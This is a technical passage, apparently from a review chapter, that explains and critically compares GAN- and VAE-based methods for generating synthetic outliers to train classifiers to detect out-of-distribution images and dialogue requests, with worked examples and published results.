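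| Image | $D(x)$ | KL penalty | Loss, $\beta=0.1$ | Loss, $\beta=1$ | Loss, $\beta=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear digit | 0.5 | 1.85 | −0.51 | 1.16 | 4.86 |
| Malformed digit | 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.08 |
| Noise | 0.001 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The generator does best by producing clear digits when $\beta$ is small, as an ordinary GAN would, and noise when $\beta$ is large. It does best with the malformed digit, the boundary sample the method is meant to produce, only when $\beta$ is between about 0.27 and 2.2. $\beta$ also sets how strongly the classifier trains on the samples, so adjusting it to change what the generator produces also changes the classifier's training.

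### Results on photographs

Lee and colleagues tested the method with a 13-layer VGGNet, a standard image classifier of the time. The table compares the method with ordinary training. "Flagged" is the percentage of OOD images the classifier flags when it accepts 95% of in-distribution images.

| Known data | OOD test images | Flagged, ordinary | Flagged, joint | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
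| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 13.7 | 25.4 | 46.6 | 66.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 13.6 | 35.0 | 39.6 | 72.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 14.0 | 39.1 | 40.7 | 75.1 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 47.4 | 90.1 | 62.6 | 97.6 |
| SVHN | Tiny ImageNet | 49.0 | 99.0 | 64.6 | 99.6 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 46.3 | 98.9 | 61.8 | 99.6 |

The SVHN classifier detected photographs almost perfectly. The CIFAR-10 classifier improved on every test set but still failed to flag about 61% of LSUN scenes. Accuracy on the original classes rose from 80.1% to 81.4% for CIFAR-10 and stayed at 93.8% for SVHN. The CIFAR-10 classifier also became slightly better calibrated, as the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell from 18.5 to 14.6 percentage points. These are best-case results, because the team tuned $\beta$ and other settings on samples from the OOD datasets.

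Joint training also did better in every case than training on samples from an unmodified GAN, which suggests that the added term helps.

Lee and colleagues also report that joint training beat training on a real outlier dataset. Their results support this only for the classifier trained to label CIFAR-10, where the real outliers were house numbers and did little to help it flag other photographs. For the classifier trained to label SVHN, the real outliers were CIFAR-10 photographs, and it flagged 100% of both Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, slightly more than with joint training.

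Other teams found much smaller gains when they ran the method themselves. Vernekar and colleagues trained classifiers on MNIST, on Fashion-MNIST and on half the classes of each. In their eighteen tests with recognisable images rather than noise, the jointly trained classifier missed fewer OOD images than an ordinary one in seven tests and more in ten, with one tie. For example, an MNIST classifier tested on letters in various typefaces missed 26.5% of them after joint training and 13.1% after ordinary training. Joint training did help against noise. The Fashion-MNIST classifier missed 32.2% of Gaussian noise images after joint training and 99.1% after ordinary training.

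*UQGAN* (Oberdiek, Fink and Rottmann, 2022) reimplemented the method for four image collections. The method raised AUROC by about one point over ordinary training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and lowered it by 1.5 points on Tiny ImageNet. Both teams were proposing rival methods and had less reason to get the best out of this one. But the original gain on CIFAR-10 also started from a classifier that ranked OOD images worse than chance. Oberdiek and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had an AUROC of 72.5%, and joint training raised it to 73.3%, within the range Lee and colleagues reached. The comparison is rough because the networks and test sets differed, but it suggests that much of the original improvement came from repairing an unusually poor detector.

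### Why the samples miss much of the boundary

An ordinary GAN had filled the two Gaussian clouds with samples, while Lee and colleagues' generator placed its samples around the edges, as intended. But the classifier in this demonstration had already been trained with the confidence loss on outliers from a square around the data. It was therefore uncertain around the clouds before the generator had produced anything, and the generator only had to learn to produce samples in that region.

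Vernekar and colleagues objected that a developer who already had such outliers would not need a generator. They trained all three networks together from the start, again on two classes of points in the plane. After much tuning, the generator produced samples close to the data, but only along part of the boundary. The samples also varied little and did not help the classifier much. They got the same result in a later experiment with two classes on opposite parts of the surface of a sphere in three dimensions. They expect the generator to cover even less of the boundary for images, which have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

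The evidence consists of plots from two toy problems, with no numerical measure of coverage, and better tuning might have given better samples. The objective itself gives a stronger reason to expect the failure. With the discriminator and classifier fixed, the generator's loss is an average over single samples:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_G}\big[\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)+\log(1-D(x))\big]$$

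Each sample's score doesn't depend on where the other samples are. If one point on the boundary has the lowest score, the generator minimises the average by putting every sample there. If the whole boundary scores equally well, putting every sample in a single cluster gives the same loss as covering the boundary. The generator can therefore lower its loss by finding one region where the classifier is uncertain, but finding the rest doesn't lower it further.

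Updating the discriminator does not supply the missing incentive. When the discriminator is the best possible for the current generator, term (c) depends on how much the generated and real distributions overlap. It ranges from −2 ln 2 (about −1.39), when they match exactly, to 0, when they don't overlap. A complete shell of samples around the data therefore gives the same value as a tight cluster on one side, provided neither overlaps the data. Actual discriminators are imperfect and usually give samples near the data somewhat higher outputs than distant ones. Even so, any pressure on the generator to spread its samples moves them over the data rather than around its edge.

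The classifier's starting state also matters. In Vernekar and colleagues' problem, the clouds are centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0), so an accurate classifier gives the two classes nearly equal probabilities only near the vertical line halfway between them. The KL penalty is zero at (0, 0). At (13, 0), just beyond the right-hand cloud, the log-odds are 260 and the penalty is about 129 nats. Data are sparse at both points, but the generator's loss is much lower at (0, 0). A trained network's logits would be less extreme, but the loss would still push the samples towards the gap between the classes and away from the outer edges.

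Having the generator and classifier both lower term (b) creates a further difficulty. The penalty changes the classifier's predictions only where they are still far from uniform, and the generator is learning to avoid those places. The generator still produces some useful samples because term (c) pulls it towards the data, where the classifier is confident.

Lee and colleagues tried a direct remedy for poor coverage, the pull-away term, which averages the squared cosine similarity between pairs of generated images and so penalises samples that resemble each other. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, it raised the share of Tiny ImageNet images flagged from 35.0% to 44.8% and of LSUN scenes from 39.1% to 49.1%, but lowered the share of house numbers from 25.4% to 13.2%. AUROC rose on all three. They left the term optional because it complicated training and they judged its benefits fairly small. For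 CIFAR-10, though, the gains of about ten points on Tiny ImageNet and LSUN are large compared with the method's other results, and such gains would be expected if poor coverage was limiting detection.

*OMASGAN* (Dionelis, Yaghoobi and Tsaftaris, 2021) encourages a GAN to generate varied outliers for anomaly detection, which treats all the known data as a single normal group. The method first trains an ordinary GAN, then a second generator for the boundary. The second generator's loss is lower for samples that are unlike the first GAN's output overall but close to at least one of its samples. A scattering term then compares pairs of samples by dividing the distance between their random input vectors by the distance between the resulting images. If two inputs 1 unit apart give images 0.01 units apart, the ratio is 100, so the term heavily penalises mapping different inputs to nearly the same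 image.

Dionelis and colleagues report average AUROC gains over other anomaly detectors of at least 24 percentage points on MNIST and 7 on CIFAR-10. Their system also retrains the first generator and adds a separate detector, so the gains can't be attributed to the scattering term alone. Their argument that the term eliminates mode collapse depends on well-chosen weights and on training reaching a suitable minimum.

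### Rewarding confident mistakes

Another approach is to train the generator to produce images that the classifier is wrongly confident about. *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples* (Sricharan and Srivastava, 2018) proposed this a few months before the coverage experiments. Its method, ConfGAN, uses nearly the same objective as joint training, but the generator maximises terms (b) and (c) instead of minimising them. Maximising (c) favours images that the discriminator recognises as generated, and maximising (b) favours images that the classifier assigns to a class with high confidence. The classifier still minimises (b), so it learns to be uncertain about those images.

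This pushes the generator to keep moving. Once the classifier has become uncertain in one region, samples there do little for the generator's objective, and the generator does better by finding another region where confidence is still high. The classifier is then trained to be less confident there too. But the samples can still be bunched together at any one moment, and the classifier may become overconfident again in a region that the generator has left. The objective also doesn't keep the samples close to the data. Sricharan and Srivastava see this as an advantage because the generator can search beyond the boundary, but a larger space is also harder to cover.

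ConfGAN uses a different direction of the KL divergence for each network. The classifier still minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,P_\theta)$, because this form gives stronger gradients towards uniform predictions. The generator maximises the reverse form, $\mathrm{KL}(P_\theta\,\|\,\mathcal{U})$. The original form would be a poor objective for the generator because it can be large even when the classifier is undecided. Suppose a classifier with ten classes gives one class a probability of $e^{-50}$ and divides the rest equally among the other nine. The original form is then about 4.7 nats, compared with 1.85 for a confident prediction of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others. A generator could increase this value indefinitely by making a single class ever less likely. The reverse form is higher for the confident prediction, at about 1.8 nats, than for the undecided one,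 at about 0.1.

Sricharan and Srivastava first tested ConfGAN on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, with Fashion-MNIST as the OOD data. Lee and colleagues' method generated images that looked like complete characters, while ConfGAN generated sharp fragments of characters. A classifier that learns to be uncertain about images that resemble complete characters may also lose confidence on genuine ones. ConfGAN clearly outperformed Lee and colleagues' method and came close to a classifier trained with Fashion-MNIST images as outliers.

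The method's AUROC was about 12% higher on average than joint training's for a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on SVHN, ImageNet and LSUN. The method also beat the others on every measure, except with a classifier trained and tested on SVHN. The experiments support the new goal, but they measured only outlier detection, so they don't show how much of the space the generator searched.

### Surrounding each class separately

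UQGAN, by Oberdiek and colleagues, generates outliers for one class at a time, and its classifier has a separate yes-or-no output for each class. An outlier for "cat" can look like a dog without harming the classifier's training, because its loss affects only the "cat" output. The generator therefore has to surround several fairly compact groups of images, one per class, instead of one irregular collection.

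Training begins with a conditional autoencoder, whose encoder compresses images into codes and whose decoder reconstructs the images, both using class labels. It resembles a VAE but doesn't force the codes to follow a standard distribution. Oberdiek and colleagues chose it because its reconstructions looked better. They then freeze it and train the GAN on its codes, which are much smaller than images. The generator takes random noise and a class label and outputs a code, which the decoder turns into an image for the classifier.

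Three considerations shape the generated codes:

- A critic compares them with the codes of real images from the same class. It replaces the usual discriminator and estimates the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to match another. Unlike term (c) with an ideal discriminator, this distance keeps changing when the two distributions don't overlap, so it can still guide the generator towards the data.
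- The classifier's output for the class draws the generator towards images that the classifier places outside it.
- A regulariser spreads the codes around the class. From the position of a real image's code, it measures the angle between the directions to each pair of generated codes, and charges $-\log(\text{angle}/180°)$. Codes on opposite sides cost nothing, codes at a right angle cost 0.69, and codes only 1° apart cost 5.19.

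The classifier's "cat" output, for example, learns from photographs of cats as positive examples, and from photographs of the other known classes and generated images as negative ones. A setting between 0 and 1 sets the share of weight given to the real negatives, and detection was best at values of 0.5 to 0.6.

Because the outputs are separate, they don't have to sum to one, and all of them can be low. Write $a_y$ for the estimated probability that an image belongs to class $y$, after a correction for the balance of positive and negative examples in training. With equally common classes, the probability of class $y$ given that the image belongs to some known class is $a_y/\sum_j a_j$. The in-distribution score averages the outputs with these probabilities as weights:

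$$S_{\text{in}}(x)=\sum_y a_y\,\frac{a_y}{\sum_j a_j}$$

Suppose there are five classes, and one output is 0.9 while the others are each 0.01. The top class has a probability of about 96%, and the score is 0.86. If one output is 0.02 and the others are each 0.0002, the top class has about the same probability, but the score is only 0.02. The classifier can therefore indicate both which known class an image most resembles and that the image probably belongs to none of them, which a softmax output can't do.

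Oberdiek and colleagues trained on half the classes of each image collection. The OOD test data were the other half plus several other collections, such as house numbers and clothing. They also tried UQGAN and an ordinary classifier with dropout at test time, which averages repeated predictions made with random parts of the network switched off. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
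|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, scored by MSP | 97.07 | 72.52 | 67.68 | 61.53 |
| Ordinary with dropout | 97.69 | 77.56 | 67.75 | 63.35 |
| Separate outputs, no generated outliers | 97.12 | 72.52 | 62.99 | 55.19 |
| Joint training with a GAN | 98.15 | 73.33 | 68.66 | 59.99 |
| GEN | 97.78 | 86.01 | 77.43 | 84.65 |
| UQGAN | 98.03 | 86.49 | 80.11 | 79.25 |
| UQGAN with dropout | 98.58 | 89.64 | 80.75 | 94.96 |
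| Separate outputs, real outliers from the test collections | 99.90 | 91.38 | 92.91 | 95.75 |

Separate outputs improved detection only when the classifier was trained with generated outliers. AUROC then rose by 14 points on CIFAR-10, 17 on CIFAR-100 and 24 on Tiny ImageNet.

It is less clear that surrounding each class separately caused the gain. GEN, an earlier method, also trains a GAN on the codes of an autoencoder (a VAE) but doesn't separate the classes. Its CIFAR-10 result is only half a point below UQGAN's, well within the 1.6-point spread reported for GEN, and on Tiny ImageNet it did better than the version of UQGAN without dropout. Much of the advantage over joint training may therefore come from working with codes instead of pixels. The 16-point gain from adding dropout to UQGAN on Tiny ImageNet is also hard to explain, since dropout added less than 2 points to an ordinary classifier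 on the same dataset.

The test data are weighted towards obviously different images. In the CIFAR-10 test, SVHN contributes about 26,000 images and the five unused CIFAR classes contribute 5,000, with no adjustment for the imbalance. A detector could therefore score well overall while often missing the near-OOD images from the unused classes.

UQGAN raised classification accuracy on the known CIFAR-10 classes from 82.4% to 87.3%, or to 90.3% with dropout. On Tiny ImageNet, it lowered accuracy from 36.1% to 34.3% without dropout. With dropout, it reached 45.6%, compared with 43.5% for an ordinary classifier with dropout. These accuracies are low even for 2022 because the networks were small and were trained on half of each collection.

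More recent work applies the idea of steering a generator with a classifier to diffusion models, which produce an image by gradually removing noise. *GOOD* (2025) uses an existing classifier to guide an already trained diffusion model towards sparse regions, so the two networks don't need to be trained together. The distribution learned by the diffusion model may still restrict the diversity of the outliers, which the paper lists as a limitation.

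### Generating sentences

All these methods train the generator by passing gradients back through the image. If making a pixel slightly darker would raise the discriminator's output, the gradient reflects this, and training can adjust the generator's weights to darken the pixel. A sentence consists of separate words, and a word can't be shifted slightly from "lamp" toward "radio". A small change in the generator's weights usually leaves the chosen word the same and occasionally replaces it with a completely different one, so the gradient through that choice is zero almost everywhere and can't be used to train the generator.

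The problem matters for dialogue systems, which classify a user's request by its intent, such as setting an alarm. *Out-of-domain Detection for Natural Language Understanding in Dialog Systems* (Zheng, Chen and Huang, 2019) gives the example of a user asking a phone without Bluetooth to turn Bluetooth on. The request is worded like many that the phone supports, so a classifier may confidently assign it to the wrong intent. Zheng and colleagues wanted to generate outliers of this kind, with familiar wording but no supported intent.

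They have the GAN generate continuous codes for sentences rather than the words themselves. An autoencoder first learns to turn a sentence into a code and to reconstruct the sentence from it. During this training, they add random noise to each code so that nearby codes also decode to sensible sentences. The GAN then learns to imitate the codes of real requests. Gradients work normally here because the codes can change by small amounts. The decoder turns the generated codes into sentences.

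Imitation alone would produce more supported requests, so Zheng and colleagues add a second classifier that learns to predict the intent of reconstructed sentences. Its gradients push the generator towards codes whose sentences fit all intents equally well. This classifier plays the same role as term (b) in joint training, while the GAN keeps the wording familiar. The intent classifier that the system will use then trains on the generated sentences, with a penalty for confident predictions. The autoencoder can also learn from unlabelled requests in user logs, including unsupported ones, which the labelled data lack. In experiments on two datasets, the generated sentences improved OOD detection, and unlabelled data improved it further.

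The autoencoder has to be trained too, and its errors carry over into the generated sentences. *OodGAN* (Marek and Auvray, 2021) removes the autoencoder by building on SeqGAN, a GAN that generates text word by word. SeqGAN treats each choice of word as an action and the discriminator's rating of the sentence as a reward. Training makes the choices in highly rated sentences more likely, as in reinforcement learning, so no gradient has to pass through the words. However, the training signal is noisier because one rating has to guide every choice in a sentence.

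Marek and Auvray report that their sentences reduced FPR95 by 67% on the ROSTD dataset and by 28% on the OSQ dataset, relative to the best earlier results. The practical benefit depends on the starting rate, since a 67% relative reduction would bring a rate of 30% down to about 10%, or 3% down to 1%.

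## Generating outliers with a variational autoencoder

GANs often fail to generate outliers along much of the boundary around the known data. In October 2019, Vernekar and colleagues proposed using a conditional VAE instead, which requires no adversarial training. Its encoder shows where the training images are dense in latent space and where they become sparse.

Vernekar and colleagues assume that each class of images lies near its own low-dimensional surface, with sparse regions between the surfaces. They distinguish two types of outliers. Type I outliers lie off every surface, like a digit covered in faint speckle. Type II outliers lie on a surface but just beyond the part that the training images occupy, like a 4 with its strokes bent further than in almost any real example.

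### Type I: stepping off the surface

To make a type I outlier, the method moves a training image a short way in a direction perpendicular to the surface:

1. Encode the training image $x$ with its class label. The encoder outputs a distribution over codes, and the method takes its mean as the code $z$.
2. Compute the Jacobian $J$ of the decoder $g$ at $z$. This matrix has a row for each pixel and a column for each latent coordinate. Each column gives the rate at which the pixels change as that coordinate increases, so the columns point along the surface.
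3. Find the vectors perpendicular to every column of $J$. Together they form its left null space, and they point straight off the surface.
4. Pick a random vector $v$ of length 1 from that space and a random distance $\beta$ between 0.1 and 1.0. The outlier is $\tilde{x}=x+\beta v$.

Here $\beta$ is a distance, unrelated to the weight on the penalty in the confidence loss.

Vernekar and colleagues observe that type I outliers differ from real digits mostly in the background. A corner pixel is black in almost every MNIST image, so no latent coordinate changes it, and any change to it moves the image off the surface. The changes are also faint. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a vector of length 1 spread over 784 pixels changes a typical pixel by 1/28, or about 9 of the 255 grey levels. At the shortest distance, the change is less than one level.

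### Type II: going to the edge of the surface

Type II outliers come from the decoder itself, so they stay on the surface it has learned:

1. Encode all the training images of one class, and compute the mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$ of their codes. This fits a single Gaussian to the class.
2. Compute each code's Mahalanobis distance from the mean. This measures distance in standard deviations and allows for correlations between coordinates. Find the distance $r$ that encloses 95% of the codes.
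3. Pick random points spread evenly over the surface at that distance, the ellipsoid $(z-\hat\mu)^{T}\hat\Sigma^{-1}(z-\hat\mu)=r^2$.
4. Decode each point with the class label, and repeat for the other classes.

The more coordinates a code has, the larger $r$ is. For exactly Gaussian codes, $r$ is 1.96 with one coordinate, 3.94 with the eight that Vernekar and colleagues used for MNIST, and 4.28 with the ten they used for Fashion-MNIST.

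By construction, 5% of the genuine training codes lie outside the ellipsoid. MNIST has about 6,000 training images per class, so around 300 real examples of each digit are further from the centre than the type II outliers. The classifier therefore has to accept these unusual digits while rejecting generated images whose codes are slightly closer to the centre.

### Both procedures on a circle

Suppose an image has two pixels, a code has one coordinate, and the decoder is $g(z)=(\cos z,\sin z)$. The surface is then a circle of radius 1, and $z$ is the angle around it.

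At $z=0$ the decoder outputs the point (1, 0). The Jacobian's single column, $(-\sin z,\cos z)$, is (0, 1) at this point, so the surface runs vertically there. The perpendicular directions are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and a type I step of 0.5 gives (1.5, 0) or (0.5, 0). Repeating this for training points at other angles produces one arc of outliers outside the circle and another inside it.

Now suppose the class's codes have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. The range that contains 95% of them extends 1.96 × 0.3 on either side of the mean, so the type II points are $z=\pm0.588$. They decode to about (0.83, 0.55) and (0.83, −0.55), which are on the circle at the two ends of the arc where the training points lie.

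A classifier needs both kinds of outlier here. It needs the two type II points to learn to reject (0, 1), which lies on the circle well past the training data, and the type I arcs to learn to reject (3, 0), which is off the circle.

The example also shows why $\beta$ must stay small. A step of 2 towards the centre would take (1, 0) to (−1, 0), which is back on the circle. If another known class lay there, the method would label a valid example of that class as an outlier.

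### Why type I needs so many samples

An MNIST image has 784 pixels and its code has 8 coordinates, so 784 − 8 = 776 independent directions are perpendicular to the surface at every training image. Generating one outlier for each combination of plus and minus signs along these directions would produce $2^{776}$, or about $10^{234}$, outliers for a single training image. Applying the same rule to the codes gives only $2^8=256$ type II outliers per class. Vernekar and colleagues treat the number of perpendicular directions as a rough measure of how hard the task is. They report that a few samples were enough in practice, judging by their detection results, but they did not vary the number.

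Finding one perpendicular direction takes less computation than finding all 776 basis vectors. A program can draw a random vector of 784 numbers and subtract the part that lies along the eight columns of $J$. On average, this part, which lies along the surface, makes up 8/784 of the random vector's squared length, or about 1%.

Ordinary pixel noise is therefore already close to a type I perturbation, and using the Jacobian removes only the last 1%. Vernekar and colleagues did not test whether removing it works better than plain noise. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that noise-distorted images made poor outliers, which is a reason to doubt that type I samples would help much on their own.

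Noise cannot replace type II outliers, though. A noise vector that moved an image one unit along the surface would typically also move it almost ten units off the surface. The chance that at least half of a noise vector's squared length lies along the surface is less than 1 in $10^{110}$. Reaching the edge of a class while staying on the surface requires a model of the surface, and providing that model is the VAE's main contribution.

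### Results on digits and clothing

Vernekar and colleagues trained a classifier to assign all the outliers to an extra output, called a reject class. They compared it with joint GAN training, ordinary MSP, ODIN and a Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an input's internal features lie from the averages for the known classes. The table gives the percentage of OOD images each detector missed when it accepted 95% of in-distribution images.

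| Known data | OOD test images | MSP | Joint GAN | ODIN | Mahalanobis | VAE outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | EMNIST letters | 28.0 | 31.0 | 25.7 | 31.2 | 1.6 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 1.6 | 7.9 | 0.4 | 94.2 | 0.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 84.5 | 87.4 | 70.2 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Omniglot characters | 39.0 | 59.8 | 9.6 | 58.4 | 0.0 |
| Digits 0–4 | Digits 5–9 | 18.2 | 21.9 | 20.4 | 50.0 | 23.0 |
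| Digits 0–4 | EMNIST letters | 25.3 | 22.1 | 26.4 | 12.9 | 3.7 |
| Clothing classes 0–4 | Clothing classes 5–9 | 73.5 | 55.8 | 29.2 | 75.8 | 19.7 |

The classifier trained on VAE outliers missed fewer unfamiliar inputs than the jointly trained classifier in fifteen of the eighteen tests with recognisable images, tied in two and missed more in one. Accuracy on the known classes fell slightly, from 99.0% to 98.9% on MNIST and from 91.9% to 91.2% on Fashion-MNIST.

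Vernekar and colleagues gave the competing methods an advantage by tuning ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector separately for each OOD test set, while keeping a single configuration for their own method. But they scored their own classifier in two ways and published only the better result. The probability of the reject class did better in most experiments, and the top probability among the known classes did better for digits 0 to 4. A developer would have to choose between the two scores before seeing the unfamiliar inputs.

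The failure on digits 5 to 9 matters because those digits are the most realistic near-OOD test of the group. On them, the method did slightly worse than joint training and clearly worse than MSP from an ordinary classifier. Yet the same classifier, trained on digits 0 to 4, missed only 3.7% of letters.

The way the images were prepared may explain this. The unseen digits come from the same collection as the known ones and were cropped and centred in the same way, whereas the letters come from a collection that other researchers prepared. Type I outliers train the classifier to react to light in pixels that are normally black. If the letters reach into those pixels, the classifier can reject them without recognising their shape. The result on clothing is consistent with this explanation, since most of the unseen classes are shoes and bags, which have very different outlines from the known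 tops, trousers and dresses.

The clothing score may also hide a complete failure on one class. Shirts make up a fifth of the unseen clothing and closely resemble the T-shirts, pullovers and coats the classifier was trained on. A detector that missed every shirt and caught everything else would miss 20%, close to the reported 19.7%. Vernekar and colleagues do not break the result down by class.

They also do not give separate scores for the two kinds of outlier. They mention a substantial gain from adding type II samples but give no figures, so it is unclear how much the more demanding type I procedure contributes.

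To check coverage, they returned to the problem of two classes on a sphere in three dimensions, where the jointly trained GAN had reached only part of the boundary. The type II outliers formed a closed loop around each class. They argue that type I outliers are also varied, because each starts from a different training image. Spreading the starting points over the data prevents the generator from putting all its samples in one place, but it does not guarantee good coverage of 776 directions.

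### Where the assumptions can fail

All these experiments used small greyscale images. Vernekar and colleagues left CIFAR and ImageNet to future work.

Fitting one Gaussian per class works badly if a class has two distinct forms, such as sevens with and without a crossbar. Suppose the sevens' codes form two equal clusters along one coordinate, centred at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The range that encloses 95% of the codes ends at about ±3.8, so the type II points all fall outside it and none fall near 0, even though there are practically no training examples there. VAE training reduces this risk by pushing the codes towards a single Gaussian, but it doesn't remove it.

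The procedure also assumes that sparse regions of latent space decode to sparse regions of image space. This assumption fails when a VAE learns to ignore a latent coordinate, as sometimes happens, because changing that coordinate then doesn't change the image. A code at the far end of the coordinate decodes to an ordinary digit, which the classifier learns to reject.

Type I outliers depend on the fit in another way, because any real variation that the decoder does not capture counts as a direction off the surface. Handwriting probably varies in more than eight ways, so some perpendicular directions may lead to legitimate digits. The problem should be worse for photographs, because VAEs tend to blur fine texture, which leaves real texture off the surface.

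Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources*, call the general problem mistaken OOD generation. A generator fitted to pictures of horses may produce an "outlier" that is still plainly a horse. They found that detection worsened as the proportion of such outliers rose. A 7 with faint speckle is still a 7, so Type I outliers seem especially prone to this problem.

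Their method, ATOL, accepts that generated images are unreliable and builds a practice task out of them. It works as follows:

1. Define a mixture of Gaussians in the generator's latent space, with one Gaussian for each known class. Codes where the mixture's density exceeds a threshold $\tau$ are artificial known examples, and codes in the sparse remainder are artificial outliers.
2. Train the generator so that codes far apart produce images far apart, which keeps the two groups from overlapping.
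3. Train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. At the same time, train it to represent the artificial known examples in the same way as the real training images.

If the classifier separates the artificial groups perfectly and can't distinguish artificial known examples from real ones, it must also separate the artificial outliers from the real training images. The proof assumes that training achieves both aims. If an artificial outlier were identical to a real horse photograph, no network could achieve both, because identical images get identical representations.

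### Letting a network choose the size of the step

Vernekar and colleagues set the size of their perturbations by hand. A perturbation must be large enough to change the training image meaningfully, but small enough that the resulting outlier is not easy to reject. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Classifiers using Generative Models*, Sensoy, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained a network to find the right size for each image.

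Their system encodes a training image as a code $z$ and adds random Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$. A small network $G$ reads the code and sets the spread of the noise. The decoder then turns $z+\varepsilon$ into an outlier $\bar{x}$. Two discriminators judge the result, one comparing codes and the other comparing images, and $G$ learns to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log D'(z+\varepsilon)+\log\big(1-D(\bar{x})\big)\big]$$

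The first term is high when the code discriminator $D'$ classifies the altered code as real, which keeps the outlier similar to the training data in content. The second is high when the image discriminator $D$ classifies the decoded image as generated. Training alternates between the VAE, $G$ and the two discriminators. Because every outlier starts from its own training image, Sensoy and colleagues expect to avoid the mode collapse that affects GANs.

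The objective may not work as intended if the decoder is poor. The table compares three perturbation sizes using invented discriminator outputs, first for a decoder that reproduces images sharply, then for one that blurs them. A higher objective is better.

| Perturbation | $D'$ | $D$, sharp decoder | Objective | $D$, blurry decoder | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.39 | 0.01 | −0.70 |
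| Moderate | 0.40 | 0.10 | −1.02 | 0.01 | −0.93 |
| Large | 0.05 | 0.01 | −3.01 | 0.01 | −3.01 |

With the sharp decoder, $G$ does best with a moderate perturbation. With the blurry one, the image discriminator can recognise every decoded image by its blur, so $G$ does best by barely changing the code, and the outliers would then be blurred copies of ordinary training images. The samples Sensoy and colleagues display are MNIST digits, which a VAE reproduces well, so they don't show whether this happens with photographs.

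### Counting evidence instead of sharing out probability

Sensoy and colleagues also replaced the softmax. Their classifier has a separate output for each class, and it learns to distinguish examples of that class from the generated outliers. With equal numbers of each, the best possible output for class $k$ is

$$f_k(x)=\log\frac{P_k(x)}{P_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

where $P_k$ is the density of the class and $P_{\text{out}}$ the density of the outliers. The classifier treats $e_k=\exp(f_k(x))$ as an amount of evidence, as if it had seen that many examples supporting the class. Adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters $\alpha_k=e_k+1$ of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of class probabilities is. The average probability of class $k$ is

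$$\hat{p}_k=\frac{\alpha_k}{\sum_j\alpha_j}$$

For example, if a digit classifier has ten classes, and the density of threes at an image is 90 times the density of outliers, with no evidence for any other digit, the parameters are 91 for "3" and 1 for each of the rest. This gives a probability of 0.91 for "3" and 0.01 for each other digit. An image with no evidence for any digit has ten parameters of 1, so every digit has a probability of 0.1.

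An image with 9 units of evidence for every digit also gets a probability of 0.1 for each, but here the evidence is plentiful and contradictory rather than absent. The sum of the parameters distinguishes the two cases, since it is 10 with no evidence and 100 with conflicting evidence. Earlier evidential classifiers measured uncertainty as the number of classes divided by this sum, which gives 1 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

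But in their detection tests, Sensoy and colleagues scored images by the entropy of the average probabilities, to match earlier experiments. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread, so it is the same in both cases. They acknowledge that a known image near the border between two classes may therefore look out-of-distribution. The classifier has the information needed to avoid this mistake, but the entropy score doesn't include it.

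They trained on the first five classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 and tested on equal numbers of images from the known and unseen classes. On MNIST the AUROC was 96.5%, nearly the same as the 96.6% of Lee and colleagues' jointly trained classifier. On CIFAR-10 it was 77.5%, the best of the seven methods they compared. The CIFAR-10 test is hard because the known classes include cats and automobiles and the unseen ones include dogs and trucks. The classifier also mislabelled 17% of the test images from the known CIFAR-10 classes. Training pushes it to be uncertain about images it mislabels, which lowers the detection score further.

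The comparison on CIFAR-10 did not include a plain softmax classifier or the evidential classifier without generated outliers, so it doesn't isolate the VAE's contribution. The outliers didn't improve classification accuracy, which was 83% for the evidential classifier with or without them.

### Mixing class labels

*CMG* (Class-Mixed Generation; Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2022) alters the labels and leaves the codes unchanged. A conditional VAE receives a vector that represents the class it should draw. With two classes, the vector might be (1, 0) for a cat and (0, 1) for a dog. CMG gives the decoder a mixture that never appeared in training, such as (0.5, 0.5), and uses the resulting image as an outlier.

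Mixing pairs of classes is simpler than computing Jacobians or fitting ellipsoids, but the resulting outliers are likely to fall in the gaps between known classes and less likely to surround their outer edges. A larger set of classes offers more variety, since ten classes provide 45 pairs and a hundred provide 4,950. It also increases the risk that a mixture of two classes resembles a third one that the classifier knows.

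Wang and colleagues first train the classifier on the known classes alone, then fine-tune it with the generated outliers. They had expected training on both from the start to work, but found that it worked much worse. Their code offers two versions, one with a loss based on softmax probabilities and the other with a loss based on energy, which is minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. Unlike the softmax probabilities, energy changes when all the logits rise or fall by the same amount.

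CMG's main competitor was contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent altered copies of the same image alike and different images differently. Contrastive learning compares images in pairs, so doubling the number of images processed together quadruples the number of comparisons. Wang and colleagues report that CMG achieved state-of-the-art detection at the time and trained at least ten times faster. They also report that combining CMG with CSI, a contrastive detector, improved detection further.

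### Colour images and later uses

CMG's experiments include colour photographs. Wang and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 classifiers on house numbers, LSUN scenes, Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-100, and held back some of CIFAR-10's own classes as unfamiliar. Their claim of the best results covers several colour tests, while Sensoy and colleagues ran only one.

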